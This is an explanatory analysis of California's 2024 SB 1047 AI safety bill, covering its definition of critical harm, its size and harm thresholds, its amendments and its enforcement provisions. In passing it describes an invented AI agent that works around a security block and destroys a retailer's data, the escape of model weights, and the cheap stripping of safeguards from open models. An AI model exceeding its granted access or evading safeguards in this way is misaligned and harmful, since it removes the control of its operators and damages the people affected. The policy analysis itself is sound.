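# SB 1047's "critical harm" threshold and the claim that it made the bill narrow

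## What did SB 1047 count as a critical harm, and what depended on it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes their models might cause or help cause. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Supporters called the bill narrow, largely because it defined "critical harm" to cover only harms on the scale of mass deaths or half a billion dollars in damage. Investors, industry groups, some members of Congress and some researchers disputed that description.

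The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 to 1, the Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments on 29 August by 30 to 9. The Senate votes come from the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly vote comes from the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists the members by name. Press reports gave different Assembly counts, 41 to 9 in the Los Angeles Times's *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) and 48 to 15 in CalMatters (2024), probably because the reporters took their numbers before every member's vote was in.

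### The four items

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gives its final definition of critical harm in section 22602(g) of the enrolled text, the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. A critical harm is any of four harms "caused or materially enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative". A covered model is, roughly, one that took more than $100 million of computing to train. A derivative is a copy or modified version of such a model, or a copy combined with other software. "Materially enabled" covers harm that people do with a model's help, if that help mattered.

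Item (A) covers mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether the model helped make the weapon or use it. It contains no dollar figure. If someone used a model to help scatter radioactive powder through a financial district, and few people fell ill but the clean-up cost $2 billion, that would not be a critical harm under (A). The state's lawyers would have to argue that it fell under another item.

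Item (B) covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The model must either conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it, so a general lesson in network security would not count. Losses from a series of attacks are added together. The bill defines critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on California's physical or economic security, or on health or safety there. It does not list industries. On the natural reading, a foreign power grid would qualify only if its failure had such an effect in California.

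Item (C) again requires mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, here caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision. The model's conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, and it must be conduct that would be a crime under California's Penal Code if a human did it. Only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence count, along with soliciting or abetting them. An accident caused by ordinary carelessness therefore falls outside (C), however much damage it does.

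Item (D), the catch-all clause, adds "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the first three. Much of the later argument over whether the list was narrow was about this clause.

The $500 million figure applies directly only to (B) and (C), where either that much damage or mass casualties is enough. Summaries often misstated this. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech attached "mass casualties or at least $500 million" to every kind of harm it listed, including weapons, so the radioactive powder above would count as a critical harm. The sponsors' own *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* left mass casualties out of (B) and (C). Under that summary, an attack on a hospital network that killed hundreds but destroyed little property would not meet (B), though it does under the bill's actual text. For (D), the figure matters only indirectly, as one possible measure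 of "comparable". The bill does not define "mass casualties".

From 1 January 2026, the bill would have adjusted its dollar amounts each year in line with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. This would have kept inflation from gradually pushing smaller disasters over the $500 million threshold.

### What the definition left out

The definition has three exclusions. The first covers harm from information a model gives out, if an ordinary person could reasonably find the same information in public sources other than a covered model. The sponsors' summary describes the remaining risks as "marginal risks". For example, if a chatbot repeats a weapon recipe that anyone can find with a search engine, harm caused by using that recipe does not count as critical harm.

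The second concerns covered models built into other software. If that software does damage, the harm counts only if the model contributed materially to the software's ability to do it. This would exclude, for example, an attack on a water system by a program that uses a language model only to write its status messages.

Under the third, a harm counts only if the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model caused or materially enabled it. The sponsors expected judges to apply this test much like "but-for" causation in ordinary injury cases, by asking whether the wrongdoer could have done the same thing anyway.

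### Two thresholds

The list of harms set the bill's harm threshold, which was how bad an outcome had to be to fall within the bill's scope. A separate size threshold determined which models the bill covered. Until 2027, a model would be covered if its training both took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and used computing that cost more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) would count as a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), that the most advanced models of the day were at roughly a tenth of the computing power required for coverage.

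The bill's limit on which models it covers is separate from its limit on which harms count, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, a model that cost $200 million helps a fraudster steal $1 million. Its developer has duties under the bill, but the theft is far too small to be a critical harm. In the second, a model that cost $20 million gives decisive help to people who release a nerve agent and kill thousands. The harm is as grave as any on the bill's list, but the developer has no duties under the bill for that model.

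Public argument often confused the question of which developers the bill covered with the question of which harms they had to consider. When the Assembly committee set out to correct what it called misconceptions, its first reason for describing the requirements as "not onerous" was that they applied only to models costing over $100 million. That threshold limited how many developers the bill would reach, but it didn't narrow the range of harms those developers would have to consider. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, treated the two questions separately. It first gave the $100 million test for whether the law applied to a developer, then the $500 million in damage or mass casualties that the developer had to plan against.

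Part of the size threshold was also easier to change than the list of harms. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to set the computing figures by regulation, though it could not change the threshold's dollar amounts. The sponsors' summary gives the agency no power over the list of harms. Apart from adjustments for inflation, only a new statute could have changed that list.

### The duties that referred to critical harm

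Before training began, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol that set out protections against any unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and a procedure for testing whether such a risk existed. The testing had to account for later modifications to the model. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited the release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

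Other duties continued after that. From 2026, an outside auditor was to check compliance every year. The developer also had to send the state's Attorney General an annual statement assessing the critical harms its model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. It had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. Even without actual harm, an event counted as an incident if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways: a model acting other than at a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use to cause or materially enable such a harm.

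Some obligations depended only on size, not on critical harm. A developer of a covered model had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down, and companies renting out enough computing power to train such a model had to check who their customers were. The list of critical harms therefore doesn't show that these obligations were narrow.

In the whistleblower clause, by contrast, only the harm threshold limited which models an employee could report on. Section 22607 barred developers of covered models, and their contractors, from stopping or punishing employees who took certain concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Employees could report that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "including a model that is not a covered model", even if their employer was breaking no law. The employer still had to be a developer of a covered model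 or its contractor, so the clause did not apply to a start-up that had only small models.

Section 22602(g) has a drafting flaw. It defines critical harm as harm caused or materially enabled by a covered model or its derivative, so on a literal reading a smaller model can never pose a risk of it. Courts generally avoid readings that leave words in a statute without effect, so a judge would probably have taken the clause to mean harms of the listed kinds from any model.

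### How the wording changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve printed versions of SB 1047 between February and September. In the spring, the central term was "hazardous capability". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the 20 March version. That version defined the term as a model's capability to enable one of four harms, if that harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. This condition applied to all four harms.

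The size threshold was looser at that stage because it also covered models below 10^26 operations if developers could expect similar performance from them on common benchmarks. By June, amendments had removed that alternative and added the $100 million condition. Mowshowitz argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that removing the alternative severely weakened the bill.

The Assembly privacy committee made the change to "critical harm" at its hearing on 18 June, and the change entered the printed bill two days later. The bill had already used the phrase, but only to refer to the harms listed under "hazardous capability", and the committee wanted one term instead of two. It also objected to the comparison between the world with the model and the world without it. The committee noted in its analysis that a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the bill, because the robot's creator "could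 just as easily have picked up a knife". Wiener and the sponsors replied that they had meant the comparison to exclude information people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee replaced the general test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information.

It acknowledged that this was imperfect, because advanced AI would in effect get some of the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites against liability for what their users post, and because the information on a public website might itself have come from another advanced model. Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording.

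| | Version of 20 March | Committee text of 18 June | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm | Critical harm |
| Link between model and harm | Harm "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model | "Caused or enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| Cyberattacks | At least $500 million | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | Same figures; model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions |
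| Model acting on its own | At least $500 million; conduct criminal if done by a human | Mass casualties or at least $500 million; serious or violent felony | Same figures; Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Public information | No separate exclusion | Excluded if "publicly accessible" | Excluded if "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" |

The June amendments also added mass casualties to the second and third items, which had previously covered only monetary damage. This change may explain the error in the sponsors' August summary, whose wording on those items is close to the March version.

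The June text of SB 1047 covered harms "caused or enabled" by a model. Amendments announced on 15 August, which the Legislature printed on 19 August, added "materially" before "enabled". *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains that if a criminal turns a safe model into a dangerous one, but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch, ordinary injury law would not hold the original developer responsible, and the bill was not meant to override that. While "materially" narrowed the definition, the "ordinary person" standard for public information, added in the same round, widened it. Calvin explained that a bioweapon made through expert synthesis of obscure virology papers would now count, even though all the papers were public.

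One of the three amendments between 3 July and 22 August widened item (C). It replaced "serious or violent felony" with a broader range of crimes, and "autonomously" with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

The final text thus restored part of the comparison that the committee had removed in June. Whether the model made a real difference matters again when a person misuses it, but when the model itself does the harm, as with the robot and the knife, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that someone could have done the same thing without a model.

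## Was the list of harms itself narrow?

The risk a model adds to what people can already do was central to Wiener's defence of SB 1047 by 20 May 2024, the date of *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. Wiener wrote there that developers would have to look for "a narrow class of extraordinarily harmful, hazardous capabilities" and take reasonable steps against them. He was worried about a future model that could design a novel biological weapon and work out how to use it without getting caught. He did not mean the bill to deal with things anyone can learn from a search engine, such as how to make a bomb. Wiener took this focus on "marginal risk" from researchers at Stanford and Princeton.

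The letter also compared the bill with existing law. California already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property, so a victim could sue the developer of a model of any size over harm of any scale. The bill's list of four kinds of catastrophe is short by comparison.

Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reported that Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, a sponsor of the bill, said at a town hall with Wiener that developers would have to test for an "extraordinarily narrow subset of extreme risks", such as help with bioweapons or with attacks on critical infrastructure. Kagan said these harms were chosen because, although the law already forbids them, the threat of prison will not stop a terrorist group, so the state cannot simply wait and prosecute afterwards. That reasoning fits mass-casualty weapons well but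 fits a $500 million loss of property less well, since a court can order a rich company to pay for lost property.

Most everyday complaints about AI fall outside the list. A biased hiring tool, a chatbot that defames a local mayor and a false rumour about a vaccine would normally fall far short of the harm threshold. So would ordinary fraud, although an unsupervised model that stole $500 million through thousands of small frauds could meet item (C). Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, quoted critics who wanted the state to tackle everyday harms first. The AI researcher Andrew Ng named non-consensual deepfake pornography, and the start-up chief executive Daniel Jeffries named voice-cloning scams. Wiener answered that other Californian bills dealt with discrimination, deepfakes and revenge porn, and that "You can't do everything in one bill".

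Some members of Congress made a similar complaint in a letter to Newsom on 15 August. According to SC Magazine's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*, they objected that the bill focused on hypothetical mass-casualty events and passed over misinformation and deepfakes. Critics who argue this way accept that the list is narrow but think it focuses on the wrong harms. But Goldman also reported that Ng and other prominent researchers did not consider the bill narrow at all, and the first reason opponents gave was its vague language. That charge is easier to test because it can be checked against the bill's text.

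### The catch-all clause

Supporters tended to leave out the fourth item, the catch-all clause, when they described the list. Wiener's letter mentioned weapons, damage to infrastructure and cybercrime. The campaign's web page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, lists only three "extreme risks". But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis shows that a version of the clause was in the bill by March.

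Critics feared that a politically motivated Attorney General might misuse the fourth item on the list, which covers other grave harms to public safety and security. For example, if a model produced a fake picture that embarrassed the governor, the Attorney General might call this a grave harm and ask a court to block the model. The best reply is that the clause covers only harms "of comparable severity" to the first three items. The Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that the picture was about as bad as mass deaths or half a billion dollars of damage, and would almost certainly lose.

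Courts also apply an old rule to lists like this, called *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"). When general words follow specific items, judges normally read the general words as covering only similar things. If a park bans "cars, motorcycles, lorries and other vehicles", a judge would probably allow a pram. California's Civil Code contains a version of this rule: "Particular expressions qualify those which are general." Read this way, item (D) would probably cover the $2 billion clean-up after a scattering of radioactive powder, but it would not cover an insult, a hoax or a biased algorithm.

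SB 1047, however, specified that other harms had to be comparable in severity. A lawyer for the state could argue that they therefore didn't also have to be similar in kind, because the rule is only a guide to what legislators meant and clear wording overrides it. On that argument, a very large harm of a quite different sort, such as a collapse of the banking system, might qualify if it endangered public security.

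A second uncertainty is whether item (D) covers harms that just miss items (B) and (C). If a model gave useful advice but no precise instructions to attackers who caused $800 million in damage to a pipeline, the attack would fall outside (B). The state probably could not bring it under (D) instead, because judges dislike readings that make a specific limit pointless, but the text does not rule that out.

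In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed "grave threats" in the clause to "grave harms". This narrowed the clause slightly, because a threat can exist before anyone gets hurt. But even if every court read the clause narrowly, a cautious company might still restrict its model's political output to avoid a dispute with the state.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, asked for the clause to be removed in a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, calling it "a vague catch-all critical harm provision" (Anthropic, 2024). It also asked for an exclusion for military or intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives, so that a developer would not be liable for authorised government use of force. It argued that such uses should be debated at the federal level. Anthropic listed both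 requests under "minor changes", and its own proposal kept the threshold of mass casualties or $500 million.

Wiener accepted many of the company's other proposals in August, but not these two. The enrolled bill keeps item (D) as it stood in June, except that "subparagraphs" replaces "paragraphs". None of its three exclusions mentions military or intelligence work. The nearest provision is section 22603(j), which lifts the developer's safety duties where they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a federal contract but does not change the definition of critical harm.

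The missing exclusion would have had a limited effect. Item (C) requires conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, which a lawful military strike generally is not. Item (B) covers only infrastructure that California depends on, which a foreign power grid rarely is. Military action could still have counted under (A), for example if the United States used a nuclear weapon with a model's help, or under (D). California later exempted lawful federal activity in SB 53, its 2025 AI law, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of that bill.

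### Words without definitions

In *SB 1047 is Amended*, published on Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball complained, "Almost none of the terms are particularly clear." Ball's example from the list of harms is "precise instructions" for a cyberattack. Ball argued that, depending on what "precise" means, users can trick nearly any current model into giving such instructions, and that courts would settle the meaning unpredictably. The point about courts is fair, but Ball treated the instructions themselves as a critical harm, whereas item (B) requires damage that results from an attack. If nobody follows the instructions, or the attack does $3 million of damage, no critical harm has occurred, though the developer would still have had to weigh the risk beforehand.

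"Mass casualties" is a more serious gap, because the phrase appears in each of the first three items with no number attached. "Casualties" can include the injured, and emergency services may call a bus crash a mass-casualty incident if it overwhelms the local hospital. A 2013 federal law defines "mass killings" as three or more deaths in a single incident, and the list would not be narrow if "mass casualties" had a similar threshold.

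A court would probably set the bar higher, since the phrase sits beside weapons of mass destruction and a figure of $500 million. For a rough comparison, the US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $13.2 million for 2023 when weighing safety rules, which makes $500 million equivalent to about 38 deaths. A judge wouldn't have to use this calculation, but it suggests a threshold of dozens of victims, and SB 53 later specified more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The exact number would seldom matter to a developer testing a model, because someone checking whether it can help make a pathogen cannot predict whether an attack would kill 20 people or 200.

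The bill does not define "materially enabled" either. Some feared that a developer could be liable for any contribution, however small. Zvi Mowshowitz took the phrase to mean a significant contribution that made a real difference to the outcome, and California's standard jury instructions on negligence support that reading. Under them, conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, and it normally does not qualify if the same harm would have happened anyway.

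The sponsors' "but-for" test would still leave hard cases. Suppose a group could have built a weapon unaided in three years, and a model cuts that to three months. A developer would argue that the group could have done it anyway, and the state would reply that this attack, on this date, happened because of the model. The bill also uses "materially" inconsistently. Where it describes the tests a developer must plan, it refers to the risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm, without "materially". The omission probably changes little, since the definition of critical harm already includes the word.

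### Small attacks and unintended crimes

Item (B) adds up the damage from a "series of cyberattacks". Critics could reasonably object that this lowers the threshold, since fifty attacks that each caused $10 million in damage, none of them a catastrophe, would together reach $500 million. The bill sets no time limit and does not require a single attacker. The June text referred to "multiple related incidents", but later text omitted the word "related".

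The reply is that "series" implies some connection between the attacks, such as a common attacker or plan. Attacks by fifty strangers who happened to use the same model in the same year probably would not count. Each attack also has to hit critical infrastructure, and the model has to either conduct it or provide precise instructions for it. If losses could not be added up across attacks, an attacker who crippled one water company a week for a year might never cause a critical harm.

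Item (C) raises a different problem because recklessness or gross negligence is enough, so it reaches harm that nobody intended. The 2018 Camp Fire, for example, began on a power line belonging to the utility PG&E, which pleaded guilty in 2020 to unlawfully causing a fire and to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. If a covered model had been running the maintenance of those lines with little supervision and had ignored the same warnings, the fire would probably have been a critical harm.

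Defenders of the wording could point out that such a fire is a catastrophe by any standard. The amendment that widened (C) did not lower the amount of death or damage required. There was also a practical reason to replace "serious or violent felony". California's lists of those felonies consist largely of violence, arson and burglary, so the June version might not have covered an AI agent that wiped out a bank's records.

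The final text does not make clear how to apply a mental state to software. The June version referred to a human "with the requisite mental state" doing what the model did, but the enrolled version dropped those words. A court would have to decide whether the model's outward behaviour only had to match a crime, or whether something in the model also had to resemble recklessness. The first reading is much wider, because it could make almost any destructive mistake a critical harm if it was expensive enough.

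### Half a billion dollars in practice

Cyberattacks costing $500 million are rare, but they have happened. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, put the cost for that year at about $3.1 billion, about six times the bill's threshold. By July 2024, while the Assembly was considering SB 1047, the company already expected the attack to cost at least $2.3 billion.

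The 2017 NotPetya attack passed the bill's $500 million threshold at a single company, the drug maker Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. Other large victims had losses below the threshold. The shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million, and FedEx reported about $400 million. The White House put the total damage in the billions.

SB 1047 does not define "damage", and the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how much depends on the definition. The company reported £196 million (roughly $260 million) in costs from the attack for the quarter to September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyberattacks, estimated the cost to the whole British economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), because suppliers and dealers lost business while the factories were shut. The company's figure is about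 half the bill's $500 million threshold, while the Centre's is about five times the threshold. A developer's lawyers would argue for counting only repair costs and destroyed property, and the state's lawyers would argue for including lost business.

These comparisons apply only to the dollar figure. A car factory in England is not critical infrastructure for California, and for any of these attacks to meet (B), a covered model would have had to conduct it or supply precise instructions. Still, they show that the threshold excluded nearly all cybercrime, though criminals without advanced AI had already caused damage above it.

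Hardly anyone seems to have made this comparison in 2024. Mowshowitz came closest when he answered the charge that the bill dealt with imaginary risks by pointing to that July's CrowdStrike outage, which he thought had cost more than $500 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The CrowdStrike outage shows the danger of depending on Big Tech overlords* (2024), a routine software update disabled an estimated 8.5 million computers. Because this was an accident rather than an attack, it would not have met item (B), however much it cost.

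### Four invented cases

Suppose a criminal gang uses a covered model to plan ransomware attacks on 60 hospitals. The model analyzes each network, finds a weak point and writes out the steps, and the attacks cost $700 million. If the hospitals are in California, this is very likely a critical harm under (B), because the instructions are precise, an ordinary person could not have found them elsewhere, and the losses from a series of attacks are added together. If 50 of the hospitals are in other states, the damage to them might not count, because their closure would probably not have a debilitating effect in California. The remaining ten might account for only $120 million, and the state would then have to show mass casualties among patients. If the gang had used the model only to translate its ransom notes, the case would fail wherever the hospitals were.

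In the second case, an AI agent built on a covered model works unsupervised on a retailer's servers and destroys business data worth $600 million. The loss is large enough for (C) and human oversight was limited, so (C) covers the case if a human who did the same would have committed a crime. California makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer system and delete data without permission. If the agent got around a security block to reach the files, its conduct looks like that crime. If the retailer had given it full access and it misread an instruction, a court would more likely see an ordinary mistake, which falls outside (C). Item (D) would not help the state much, because a retailer's lost records seldom endanger public safety.

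Suppose a foreign government uses a covered model to flood California with false stories about polling places. Thousands of people fail to vote, but nobody dies and no property is lost. Items (A) and (C) do not apply, and neither does (B), since misleading voters is not a cyberattack on the voting system. That leaves the catch-all clause. The state could argue that a corrupted election is as grave as $500 million in damage. A court would probably answer that the first three items define severity by casualties and damage, and that the Legislature was dealing with deepfakes in separate bills. The false stories are very likely not a critical harm, but the catch-all clause leaves some doubt.

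In the last case, a man asks a covered model how to make a poisonous gas, and the model repeats instructions that appear on the first page of any web search. He follows them and kills 200 people. This is not a critical harm, because of the exclusion for public information. It probably would be one if his first attempts had failed and the model had worked out what he was doing wrong, because that advice was not on the web page.

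## Did a narrow list of harms make the bill's demands narrow?

No developer can know in advance that its model will never help someone kill 200 people. SB 1047 therefore required every developer of a covered model to write a safety and security protocol, test the model, keep records and pay an outside auditor each year, whether or not the model ever hurt anyone. Similarly, mechanics inspect every plane even though crashes are very rare. Opponents could accept that the list of harms was short and still object that the bill required a great deal of work.

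### The cost of guarding against rare events

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had investments in nearly 100 AI companies when it wrote to Wiener on 2 August. It complained about the cost of the cybersecurity measures, detailed tests, annual reviews and audits. It also argued that because there was no agreed way to measure AI safety, neither a company nor its auditor would know when the company had done enough. The firm added that start-ups, unlike big technology firms, would have to hire lawyers, who would advise them to list every conceivable danger in their statements to the state, making the statements less useful.

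The firm also objected to the timing. It wrote that regulation of technology usually begins when a product reaches customers, whereas SB 1047 applied to developers even if they never sold the model. The bill's first duties applied before training began.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that nobody yet had the standardized evaluations a developer would need "to confirm with confidence that an AI system could cause a 'critical harm'" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On this view, a precise list of harms would not help much, because developers had no reliable way to check a model against it.

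In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...*, published in Fortune, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that the bill would make a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse, although no developer can "predict every possible use of their model". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that developers had to consider only a few grave harms and take only reasonable precautions against them. Marcus was right about the text. The original developer was also not automatically liable, since the state had to prove that the developer had broken one of the bill's duties.

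A narrower version of Li's point still holds, though. The tests had to account for later changes to the model, including strangers removing its safeguards, which is hard for a company that publishes its model's weights. Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* quoted the law professor Mark Lemley, who said that such companies cannot track what others do to their code, and that compliance would remain "a significant burden" for them even after amendments. People could already strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024). The developer of a powerful open model might therefore have had to show that the model was safe enough without safeguards.

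Some complaints were out of date. On 6 August, NVCA (2024), the American venture capital trade association, objected that developers had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The Assembly privacy committee had removed that test in June.

### How much of this was new?

Supporters replied that negligence law already required reasonable care, so the bill mostly spelled out what care meant for the largest models. Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability is limited because most software comes with a contract, which often prevents the customer from suing in negligence over a purely financial loss. That limit may protect a developer from a business that loses money through a model it has licensed, but it doesn't protect the developer from the family of someone killed in a chemical attack, because the family signed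 no contract and is not suing over a purely financial loss.

The supporters' reply is also incomplete. The bill's standard of conduct came from existing negligence law, which lets victims sue a careless company after they are hurt. But most of the bill's procedures were new. Negligence law does not require a careful company to write down its precautions, publish them, pay someone to audit them or report dangerous incidents within 72 hours.

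Wiener also argued that the largest laboratories had already promised to do the testing, first to the White House and then at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The best evidence on what such testing involved comes from Anthropic, which had a similar policy and had applied it to two major product launches. In July it called that policy a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. But it also said that senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the policy, and that the first launch still revealed many ambiguities. Under SB 1047, a company could have rewritten its policy to fix such problems, as it can with a voluntary one, but it would have had to follow the written version in the meantime and send the state any important change within 30 days.

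Wiener answered Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He pointed to draft guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had published in July, and argued that a state that waited for completely clear standards would never legislate. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered a later letter from Lofgren and seven other House Democrats. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi denied that developers would have to follow NIST's guidance. The enrolled text supports Gandhi, because it says only that a developer "shall consider" such guidance. This made compliance more flexible, but it did not answer Lofgren's main point, because a draft on good practice did not give developers a test for whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

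Finally, supporters replied that very few companies would have to do any of this. Anthropic (2024) agreed, writing to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill would affect large laboratories like itself, "while largely exempting smaller players", and that the burden on those laboratories was probably feasible. This is a good answer to the charge that the bill would crush small companies, but it relies entirely on the size threshold. If the Legislature had kept the list of harms and dropped the $100 million condition, the same paperwork could have applied to far more developers.

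The Brookings article, published two days before the veto, listed four false or doubtful claims that opponents had made about the bill:

- Developers would have to prove that their models were safe, although the bill said that the assurance it required did not mean certainty.
- They could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, although perjury requires a lie.
- They would need a "kill switch" for open models that had left their control. Brookings treated this as ambiguous, because the June wording was unclear.
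- Small companies and academics would have to comply.

None of the four is about the definition of critical harm. That fits the rest of the public argument, which was mostly about which developers the bill covered and what it required of them. But the omission does not show that everyone accepted the definition, since fair criticisms, such as Anthropic's complaint about the catch-all clause, fall outside the scope of an article about misrepresentations.

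### When could the state sue?

By the end of June, a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator were warning founders that the bill created new liability. Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that only the Attorney General could sue, and "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". If he had been right, the harm threshold would have limited lawsuits as well as duties.

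The June text let the state act before a catastrophe. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described that version, the state could get damages, an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) or a shutdown of the model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The committee listed civil penalties separately, without that condition. Wiener had also written in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the state could stop the release of a model that posed an imminent threat.

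On 23 July, Anthropic objected that the state could sue for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". It called this pre-harm enforcement and thought it unwise because the best precautions were still being researched and the state might be wrong about what works. Under Anthropic's alternative, a company would have to publish a protocol but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the company had no protocol, if it ignored or lied about the one it had, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

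Wiener's August amendments partly narrowed the bill's demands. Calvin explained that developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The amendments also dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and removed the penalty of perjury. But they made injunctions less restricted by removing the bill's own conditions and leaving the matter to general California law.

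| What the state could seek under section 22606 | What had to happen first | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty from a developer | A violation that caused any death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that was an imminent risk or threat to public safety | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations |
| Civil penalty from a company renting out computing power | A violation of its duty to check customers; no harm needed | $50,000, then $100,000 for later violations, up to $10 million for related ones |
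| Injunction | Any violation; no harm needed | None in the bill |
| Damages | Any violation, though a court would expect proof of a loss | None in the bill |

The first row shows that the penalties did not depend on critical harm. Suppose a developer skips the cyberattack tests that its own protocol requires, and a thief then uses the model to break into a water company and steal $40,000. The bill's threshold was $500 million, but the state could still ask for a penalty if it could prove that the skipped tests led to the theft. The list of critical harms limited what a developer had to guard against, but a developer that failed in that duty could face a penalty for far smaller harms. On a literal reading, a developer with poor security could even have owed a penalty for the theft of its own model.

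The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for each later violation at 30 percent. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. They did not depend on the damage, so they were the same for a $40,000 theft as for a thousand deaths. A judge could set a lower penalty for the theft, and damages would reflect the actual loss.

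A single $10 million penalty is small next to $500 million of damage, and a company that could afford to train the model could probably afford the fine. The June version was harsher because it based the penalty percentages on the full cost of developing the model, excluding labor.

Injunctions were the larger exception to Wiener's claim. Anthropic warned Newsom that the Attorney General could still use them to enforce the whole bill "before any harm has occurred", although it considered this much narrower than the earlier version. Calvin had already argued that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That limit would protect a developer who filed a form late, but it might not protect one who was about to release a model without testing whether it could help with bioweapons, and the bill's supporters probably would not have wanted it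 to.

Anthropic also worried about the auditors, who would check compliance with every duty in section 22603 under binding rules from the Government Operations Agency. Developers did not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations, but a badly written rule could still have pushed them towards particular precautions long before anything went wrong.

People on both sides misdescribed the effect of the amendments. Brookings said that the state could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, but Section 22606 contains no such limit. Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* argued that the amendments had effectively erased the bill's enforcement and that "Requirements became suggestions." The requirements were still mandatory, and a court could still order a developer to meet them, but the state could no longer fine a developer for carelessness that had not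 yet hurt or endangered anyone.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Until August, a developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care", which shifted the standard from how confident a developer could be in the result to how it behaved. A developer that ran every sensible test and missed a danger nobody could have found has taken reasonable care, though it may have been wrong to feel assured.

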